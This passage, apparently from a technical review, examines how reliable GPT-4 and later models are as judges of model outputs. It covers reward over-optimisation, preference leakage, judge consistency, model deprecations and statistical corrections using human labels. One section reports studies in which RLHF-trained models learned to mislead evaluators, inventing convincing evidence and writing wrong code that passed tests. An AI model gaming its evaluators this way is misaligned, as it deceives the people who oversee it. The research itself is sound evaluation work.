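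| Source of training labels | Judge of the win rates | Variance of the labels | Win rates as optimisation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated annotators, with 25% of labels flipped | The same 13, without flips | 0.43 | Rose, then fell |
| One GPT-4 prompt | The same GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | Kept rising |

In training on human data, PPO reached its best results after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. Crowdworkers preferred PPO in 55% of comparisons and best-of-1024 sampling in only 51%, no more than best-of-16. A researcher who used GPT-4 for both labels and verdicts would have wrongly concluded that more optimisation is always better and that best-of-1024 is much better than PPO.

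The variance figures measure how often a new label differs from the majority of three others. GPT-4's labels differed from its own majority about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a crowdworker's labels and the human majority. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, with more mistakes for a policy to exploit. GPT-4's labels are so consistent that a reward model can learn them almost perfectly.

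A follow-up experiment with best-of-n sampling supports this explanation. When the researchers flipped labels at random, win rates fell at high n, and this noise accounted for most of the effect. Without the flips, win rates kept rising even with all 13 simulated annotators, whose variance was 0.26, so varying the models and prompts was not enough to reproduce the human pattern.

The researchers tried several rates of flipping and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced a decline. The simulated curve matches the human one partly because of that choice, so the match gives only limited independent support for the explanation.

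### Better labels or a blind judge?

The experiment changed the labels and the judge at the same time, so it can't separate two possible reasons why the GPT-4 curve kept rising. Consistent labels may have trained a better reward model, in which case the policies really did keep improving. Or the policies may have got worse in ways that GPT-4 didn't detect, because it had the same preferences as the reward model. Telling them apart would require crowdworkers to judge the policies trained on GPT-4's labels at every stage, and GPT-4 to judge those trained on human labels.

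Dubois and colleagues did have crowdworkers judge one policy trained on GPT-4's labels, after 30 steps of PPO:

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

People preferred the policy trained on GPT-4's labels to the SFT starting point, while the noisy labels produced no gain. This favours the first explanation, at least early in training. It doesn't show what people would have thought of a policy trained for much longer, which is when the human and GPT-4 curves diverged.

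GPT-4 can detect over-optimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates to measure the true quality of policies trained with DPO and similar methods. These win rates rose and then fell, and the earlier formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic curve. Penalising length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. In *SuperHF* (2023), GPT-4 judged responses from some policies very unfavourably, and those policies may have over-optimised their training reward. GPT-4 is therefore a better check on over-optimisation when the training signal comes from a source other than GPT-4.

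### Training on the judge's own preferences

If GPT-4 labels a policy's training data and then judges the trained policy, it can make the same mistake twice. Suppose it rates answers with a closing summary higher than people do. The policy learns to add summaries, and GPT-4 then scores it higher for them. Self-preference can have the same effect if the policy learned from text that GPT-4 wrote.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect when the judge is related to the model that generates the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a copy of a small base model on each set of responses. The resulting three "students" differed only in their teacher. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

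For each pair of students, the preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers:

deviation = (win rate from own teacher − average) / average

The score is the mean of the two students' deviations. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. That student's average is 50%, so its deviation is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Gemini's student has the same deviation, so the score is 20%. The score is relative to the average win rate, so if the students are level on average, the extra win rate in percentage points is only half the score, or 10 points here.

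The table shows the results for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers. The last column assumes that the students are level on average:

| Relation between judge and training data | Leakage score | Win rate from the related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the responses | 23.6% | 62% |
| Judge's student wrote the responses to new prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| Another model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% | 54% |
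| Older series from the same company judged them | 2.8% | 51% |
| Judge only labelled pairs, for DPO | 5.2% | 53% |

In the same-series row, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the older-series row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged those students. Switching to another recent model from the same company therefore reduced the leakage but did not remove it.

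Training on a teacher's labels caused much less leakage than training on its text. In the DPO test, each teacher only chose between existing responses, so its student never imitated the teacher's writing. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who train on GPT-4's labels, but Li and colleagues did not test the prolonged optimisation that caused problems in AlpacaFarm.

The effect was also close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, with scores of −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for students based on Qwen 2.5 14B. All the large scores, from 16.4% to 27.9%, involved Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, and three teachers are too few to show how common leakage is. Because the score involves no human verdicts, it shows that teachers favour their own students relative to each other, but not which teacher is closer to human opinion.

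Li and colleagues used human labels in a smaller test with GPT-4 as the judge. In each pair, one response came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which had been trained on text from OpenAI models. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other response than when they preferred the related model's. With a prompt meant to counter the bias, the gap was 18.3 points. Some of the gap may come from other preferences, such as one for longer responses, but a gap this large could easily reverse the result of a close comparison.

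Familiar style seems to explain much of the leakage. When the researchers had another model rewrite the responses in a neutral style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The teachers mostly did no better than chance at recognising their own students' responses, so removing model names from the judge prompt would not help.

### When training misleads people too

Human verdicts are a useful check on GPT-4 only if training has not made the policy better at misleading people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten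 minutes for each program. None knew whether a response came from the model before or after PPO training.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong responses accepted, before | Wrong responses accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | Human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
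| Programs | Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students devised, even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training than before (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't careless.

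The programming reward would have passed the usual test for a judge. It correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). But the model trained on it learned to satisfy people without solving more problems. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong responses misled people far less often.

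These people judged one response at a time, under a time limit, and only for correctness. They might have caught more mistakes with more time or with two responses side by side. But quick judgments are normal in human evaluation. If GPT-4 and a hurried annotator both choose a wrong answer that is more convincing, their match still counts as a success in the agreement rate.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that errors learned from one judge can also mislead others. A small Qwen model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference solution, and trained on the results with DPO. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Other judges also accepted more of its wrong answers:

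| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

A second judge therefore offers weaker protection after this kind of training than before it. A control run shows that the judge's reward caused the problem. When the same training method rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

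Zhou made the effect large by having the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the largest possible gap shrinks as accuracy rises. When the model reasoned first and got 84% right, the gap was only about 9 points. False acceptances fell from 72% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. Like a reference solution, this remedy works only for questions with one right answer.

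### Choosing among responses to one prompt

Researchers also use judges to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, either to show a user or to build training data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well GPT-5 does this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, and each response had a reference score for quality. GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, and its pick was the response it scored highest, with ties broken at random.

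Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many researchers would consider acceptable. But its choices achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

For example, if four responses have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice scores 0.74 on average and the best choice scores 0.90. Recovering 21% of that gap would raise the average only to about 0.78. GPT-5 found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

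The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts (74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores). A judge can get a good correlation by giving low scores to every response to a hard prompt, which doesn't help it choose among them. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 tied two responses in about two thirds of comparisons.

A pairwise win rate avoids part of this problem, because each verdict compares responses to the same prompt. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which response was better raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% and cut ties from 60% to 4%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. In stricter tests with four responses, pairwise judging did not always help. Landesberg also kept the judge and the policies fixed. Training a policy on the judge's choices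 would make the judge even less dependable, because the policy would also learn from the judge's mistakes.

### Large gaps and early development

In the same study, GPT-5's pairwise accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% on the largest. This is the main argument for using a model judge early in development, when the differences can be large because one version may repeat itself or ignore the question and another doesn't. In AlpacaFarm, win rates also rose at first whether the labels and verdicts came from people or from GPT-4, and the two curves diverged only under stronger optimisation.

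Preference training doesn't always make GPT-4 and people disagree. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), human annotators strongly preferred PPO-trained models to SFT models in both Chinese and English, and GPT-4's results were very similar, though it called more ties. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) compared several PPO-trained policies using the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. Both studies compared only finished policies, so they can't show when during training a split would begin.

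If ties are left out, 91% agreement guarantees that GPT-4 picks the policy people prefer only when that policy wins more than 59% of human comparisons. At 66.3%, GPT-5's accuracy on small differences, the policy would have to win about 84% of them, and neither of two closely matched policies would win that often.

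## Does a stronger model make a more reliable judge?

Models newer than GPT-4 are usually better at spotting wrong answers, but they don't consistently match human preferences any better. Some contradict themselves more often than much smaller models. Researchers still have to choose a newer judge, because OpenAI appears to have withdrawn every version of GPT-4 from its standard API by November 2026.

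### Spotting errors

GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 2023 largely because it lacked ability, and later judges make fewer such mistakes. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found the correct response far more often than GPT-4o. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) found a similar trend when judges had to decide whether two entries refer to the same thing. Agreement with the consensus of two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

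The gains are less regular when the judge has the right answer in front of it. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models score 1,994 answers to questions about documents by comparing them with reference answers. Three expert annotators did the same task, marking each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The researchers calculated each model's kappa with each annotator separately and averaged the three, which makes the result comparable with the kappa between annotators:

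| Judge | Average kappa with an annotator |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.81 |
| Another annotator | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, chat version | 0.72 |

Two open models from April 2024 did best, and the chat version of GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. Strictness alone doesn't explain GPT-5's result. A judge that is stricter than people can have a low kappa even when its scores rise and fall with theirs, but GPT-5's correlation with the human scores was also about the same as GPT-4's (0.81).

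Han and colleagues call Mixtral, Llama 3 and two other models "super-consistent" because they agreed with people unusually well. They could not tell whether these models were more reliable than a person or just missed subtleties that divide people. The label also depends on how much kappa varied among only three pairs of annotators, so a lead of 0.01 means little. The judges had reference answers, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would choose the more helpful of two responses.

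### Giving the same verdict twice

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges contradict themselves. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different strength. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to a comparison between fine-tuned versions of one model. The table shows how often the two orders gave conflicting verdicts:

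| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16% | 41% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Two different people | 15% | 33% |

The strongest judge was the most consistent, but among the others, stronger judges weren't always more consistent. Qwen3-4B contradicted itself less than both GPT-5 and a model from its own family with more than seven times as many parameters. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-5 fails in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but its detailed results give 44%.

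The human figures are not a fair standard for consistency, because Feng and colleagues showed the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The 33% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between annotators, and Gemini's 25% doesn't show that it is more consistent than one person judging the same pair twice.

The study didn't include GPT-4, which gave conflicting verdicts on 35% of pairs of very similar answers in the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues. The best newer judges may be more consistent, but the two studies used different questions and prompts.

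Some of the inconsistency comes from judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and reused it for every pair, conflicts fell by 16%. More reasoning also helped a little, though neither change ensures that a judge's criteria are right.

### The ceiling on agreement with people

Even a very capable judge can't always agree with people who disagree with each other. If 70% of people would choose response A and 30% would choose B, a judge that picks A matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on that pair.

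Researchers seldom know how people would divide on each pair, but they can often estimate h, the rate at which two people agree. If there are no ties and the annotators come from the same population, the highest possible agreement between a judge and one person lies between

h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2

Volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time on the DPO paper's main comparison, which puts the ceiling between 65% and 77%. It is 65% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, and 77% if they divide in the same proportion on every pair.

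On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of non-tied first-turn votes, so the ceiling for a judge's agreement with people is roughly 81% to 89%. GPT-4 reached 85% in 2023, so later judges could gain about four points at most. This probably explains why GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 score almost the same on MT-Bench, although one of them is much better at finding errors.

Ties further limit how often a judge can agree with people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. A judge that is better at telling which answer is right won't necessarily be better at predicting when a particular person will call a tie.

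### Human taste

Even where there is room for improvement, newer models have not consistently come closer to human ratings. He and colleagues ran three of them on the same code summaries, commit messages and readability ratings as the older judges. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the pooled human label more closely than the older judge did in four of nine comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did so in two each. These are four of the nine, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

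| What people rated | GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Held-out human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.56 |

The comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original researchers picked them as the best of several on these same ratings, and the newer models had to use prompts chosen for the older ones. But each newer model also did significantly worse than the held-out human in all nine comparisons.

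*DSArena* (2026) tested current judges against users' votes. Users submitted data-analysis tasks, received reports from two anonymous models and voted for the better report. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro matched the user's vote 66% to 67% of the time. GPT-4o achieved about the same rate on Chatbot Arena votes in 2024, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Each pair had only one vote, so the study can't show how close the judges came to the highest agreement possible.

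The judges may disagree with users partly because the judges are better at spotting errors. On 37 pairs, all three judges thought one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users chose it in 41%. The sample is small, and the judges decided which report was more correct. If they were right, a judge could become more accurate and agree with users less often.

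In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what judges notice from what they value. They had 21 models pick the better response in 50,013 pairs and compare the two responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and specificity. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the qualities. For example, 19 judges all found one home-workout plan more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

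The judges weighted these qualities differently, with Gemma 3 27B giving more weight to empathy than to correctness. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, even though the judges' comparisons of individual qualities stayed the same. A stronger model may therefore detect more and still weight qualities differently than users do. Differences in what judges detect also matter, since judges that chose different winners agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time.

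Creative writing is especially hard for models to judge. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 models matched human writing preferences in 53.9% of pairs on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its high setting, matched them in only 48.1%, and models that reasoned before judging showed no consistent advantage.

### Can anyone rerun a GPT-4 win rate?

"GPT-4" covers several models that OpenAI released over about a year, and a paper that gives only the name leaves its judge unclear. Judge's Verdict, for example, lists one simply as "gpt-4". OpenAI gives these shutdown dates for the main versions:

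| Version | Released | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | November 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | January 2024 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | April 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

The October dates come from an advance notice. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any of these models, so OpenAI almost certainly shut them down in October as planned. The same notice also listed an October date for gpt-4-1106-preview, AlpacaEval's judge in 2024, but a user who replied to the *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's forum pointed out that this model was already unavailable.

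GPT-4 was also available through Microsoft's cloud service, but Microsoft scheduled both 2023 versions without "preview" in their names for withdrawal in June 2025, according to its *model retirements* page. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help most researchers.

Researchers therefore can't, by ordinary means, use the same judge to rerun the comparisons behind published GPT-4 win rates or to add a new policy to an old table. If the original researchers saved GPT-4's verdicts, others can still recalculate the win rate or apply a different tie rule. Elangovan and colleagues, for example, reused the MT-Bench verdicts.

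A new judge may rank models in the same order but with different margins between them. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user didn't ask for, GPT-5.5 came first in the Recovery category with all three judges. Its lead over the second-best model was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. The top places in the overall ranking changed with the judge. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following instructions, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. Their kappa on individual items was only 0.53 to 0.64, and most of the differences in rank were between models with close scores. Changing the judge is therefore riskiest when researchers compare fine-tuning methods whose scores are close.

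OpenAI will withdraw the replacements too, GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. It now recommends replacing GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. In Han and Kim's test, which ran Luna without reasoning, the model did no better than chance at picking the winners chosen by Chatbot Arena's human voters.

Luna looks much better in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), where it was among the three best judges. But that ranking measures agreement with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, not with people. To make an evaluation repeatable, a researcher can choose a judge with downloadable weights and keep a copy.

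### Who checks the new judges?

No single model has taken GPT-4's place. Recent evaluations use models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, and some of their authors tested the judge against people first:

- *AISE-Bench* (2026) compared three candidates with human choices on 173 pairs of similar length, and kept Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.
- *AgentAbstain* (2026) checked GPT-5.4 on 277 responses, judged one at a time, and found that it matched the human majority on 97%.
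- *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested four judges on 30 questions. GPT-5 agreed with people least on every criterion, below the much older Llama 3.1 70B, so the researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A new check of a model's judgments against human ones can still be too small to show much. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 84%. The paper compares this with 65% agreement between humans, a figure from a different study.

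Other researchers rely on agreement between models or on earlier validation. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) measured the reliability of GPT-5.1 and two open judges by how often they agreed with each other, a measure that can't reveal a preference they share. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini with a prompt adapted from a paper that had validated a small Llama model.

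Papers from 2026 also still cite the 2023 results. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites GPT-4's agreement of over 80% on MT-Bench and reasonably warns that it doesn't establish reliability everywhere. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) concludes, mostly from studies published in 2023 and 2024, that good judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. It credits Zheng and colleagues with showing this on Chatbot Arena, but they had no data on agreement between humans there.

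A judge that agrees with human readers on one set of responses can disagree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) built a judge from Llama and Qwen models, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with readers' average ratings of an older set of stories. The judge then compared 20 pairs of new stories by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a similar model not trained to reason. It preferred R1's story in 95% of the pairs, but R1 received only 43% of the votes from seven human readers. The readers disagreed so much that their slight preference for V3 could be chance, but their votes don't support the judge's near-unanimous preference for R1.

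## How can a small set of human labels correct a GPT-4 win rate?

A researcher can have GPT-4 or another judge compare every pair of responses, have people label a random subset of those pairs, and use that subset to estimate the judge's error and remove it from the win rate. In tests on real votes, this removed most of the bias, but it saves few human labels when the policies are closely matched. Judges then agree with people about 70% of the time, and even unlimited judge verdicts replace only about one human label in six.

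### Labelling a random subset

Suppose a judge compares a policy with its baseline on 1,200 prompts, with no ties. People then label 200 of those comparisons without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge chose the policy | Judge chose the baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the policy | 84 | 32 | 116 |
| People chose the baseline | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The policy wins 58% of these comparisons according to people and 47% according to the judge. On the 1,000 comparisons without human labels, the judge gives it a win rate of 46.8%.

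Researchers have to choose the comparisons that people label at random. If people label only the comparisons on which the judge gave inconsistent verdicts, its error on those is weak evidence of its error on the rest. Researchers can sample hard comparisons more often, but then they have to weight each label by the inverse of its comparison's chance of being selected.

### Inverting the error formula

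One method starts from the formula for the judged win rate, in which a is the chance that the judge picks the policy when people do, and b is the chance that it picks the baseline when people do. Solving that formula for the human win rate w gives

w = (judged win rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, a is 84/116, or about 0.72, and b is 74/84, or about 0.88, so

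w = (0.468 + 0.88 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.88 − 1) = 0.348 / 0.60 = 0.58

The correction turns an apparent defeat into a win. But a and b are themselves estimates from a small number of labels, and the standard error has to include their uncertainty:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + w²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − w)²b(1 − b)/m₀ ) / (a + b − 1)

Here p is the judged win rate on the n comparisons without labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labels for the policy and for the baseline. With n = 1,000, m₁ = 116 and m₀ = 84, the standard error is 5.4 points and the 95% interval runs from 47% to 69%. The 200 human labels alone have a standard error of 3.5 points, so a researcher would have done better to ignore the judge than to use this method.

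The division by a + b − 1 causes the problem. At a + b = 1 the verdict is unrelated to the human choice, and as the sum approaches 1 the interval grows without limit. With the same numbers of labels and verdicts and a human win rate of 58%:

| a and b | a + b | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 3.3 points | 52% to 64% |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 5.4 points | 47% to 69% |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 9.0 points | 40% to 76% |
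| 0.60 | 1.2 | 19.0 points | 21% to 95% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the inversion gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. If a and b are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met this condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, where they estimated GPT-4's win rate.

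### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need a and b. It adds the average difference between the human and judged results on the labelled subset to the judged win rate on the rest:

w = judged win rate + average of (human result − judge's result)

Each result is 1 if the policy wins and 0 if the baseline wins. In the example, the difference is +1 on 32 comparisons, −1 on 10 and 0 on the other 158. The average is 22/200, or 0.11, so the corrected win rate is 0.468 + 0.11 = 0.578.

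The differences have a variance of 42/200 − 0.11² ≈ 0.198, so

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + 0.198/200 ) = √(0.00025 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.035

This is much better than the inversion, but no more precise than the labels alone. A tuned version, PPI++, usually does better because it gives the verdicts less weight when they are a poor guide to the labels:

w = human win rate on the subset + λ × (judged win rate on the rest − judged win rate on the subset)

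With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance of the human and judged results divided by the product of 1 + m/n and the variance of the judged results, where m is the number of labels. In the example λ is about 0.49, so the estimate is 0.58 + 0.49 × (0.468 − 0.470) ≈ 0.579.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
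| Judge alone, 1,200 verdicts | 46.8% | 1.4 points | 44% to 50% |
| 200 human labels alone | 58.0% | 3.5 points | 51% to 65% |
| Inversion | 58.0% | 5.4 points | 47% to 69% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57.8% | 3.5 points | 51% to 65% |
| Tuned version | 57.9% | 2.9 points | 52% to 64% |

The uncorrected win rate has the narrowest interval and the only one that doesn't contain 58%. The tuned estimate is about as precise as one from 283 human labels alone, so the judge's verdicts added about as much precision as 83 more human labels would. A poor judge would make the tuned estimate only slightly less precise. If a and b were both 0.60, its standard error would be 3.4 points, compared with 19 points for the inversion.

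The inversion does have an advantage when the labelled comparisons aren't a random subset. Suppose the labels come from an easier set of prompts, on which people prefer the policy 75% of the time, while a and b stay the same. The average difference on those prompts is 18 points instead of 11, so prediction-powered inference would give about 65% for the original prompts. The inversion would still give 58%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that it stays unbiased under this kind of change.

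Ties are easier to handle with prediction-powered inference than with the inversion, because each tie can count as 0.5. With ties, the inversion requires estimating how often GPT-4 gives each of three verdicts (win, loss or tie) for each of the three human choices, which takes more human labels.

### Tests on real votes

Lee and colleagues tested the inversion on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They used the human votes on a random tenth of the comparisons to correct the win rate on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The uncorrected win rate was biased for all six models. The inversion brought the average bias close to zero. Its 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average and contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

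Correcting each win rate improved the ranking in some cases and worsened it in others. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the uncorrected win rates never put all six models in the human order, while the corrected ones did so in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, the uncorrected ranking matched the human order in 86% of trials and the corrected ranking in only 46%, because the small labelled set added more noise than the correction removed. When the researchers used 40% of the votes as labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its success rate from 61% to 75%.

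Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on newer and more evenly matched models. They used 414 to 494 human votes on Claude Opus 4 against each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. People preferred Claude in 45% to 52% of comparisons. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same comparisons, and each of 1,000 trials used a random tenth of the human votes as labels. The team also tested maximum likelihood, which finds the values of w, a and b that make the labels and verdicts most probable.

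| Method | How often the 90% interval contained the human win rate | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | From 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Inversion | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly more than 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Tuned version and maximum likelihood | About 90% | 27 to 30 points |

The inversion's perfect score is not a reason to use it, because an interval 76 points wide contains almost any plausible win rate. Chen and colleagues also proved that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the inversion unless the judge is perfect. For verdicts without ties, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as maximum likelihood, and no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts is more precise.

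However, each trial had only 41 to 49 human labels. By the usual formula, those labels alone would give 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. So the best corrections removed the judges' bias, but the judges' verdicts seem to have made the estimates no more precise than the human labels alone would.

### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the saving. Let ρ be the correlation between the human and judged results. However many verdicts a researcher collects, they can't increase the effective number of labels by more than a factor of

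1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

The proof assumes that each result has only two possible values, that the labels are a uniform random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and ignores other information about the prompts. It also compares the judge's agreement rate with the model's score, which makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. In a two-choice quiz, for example, the agreement rate is the judge's own accuracy.

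The comparison fits preferences less well. The model's score is then its win rate, which depends on its opponent as well as its ability. In the running example, the win rate is 58% and the agreement rate is 79%, so the condition for the factor of two doesn't hold. The formula with ρ still applies. For two evenly matched policies and a judge with balanced errors, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

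| Agreement rate | Largest possible factor | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 70% | 1.19 | 16% |
| 80% | 1.56 | 36% |
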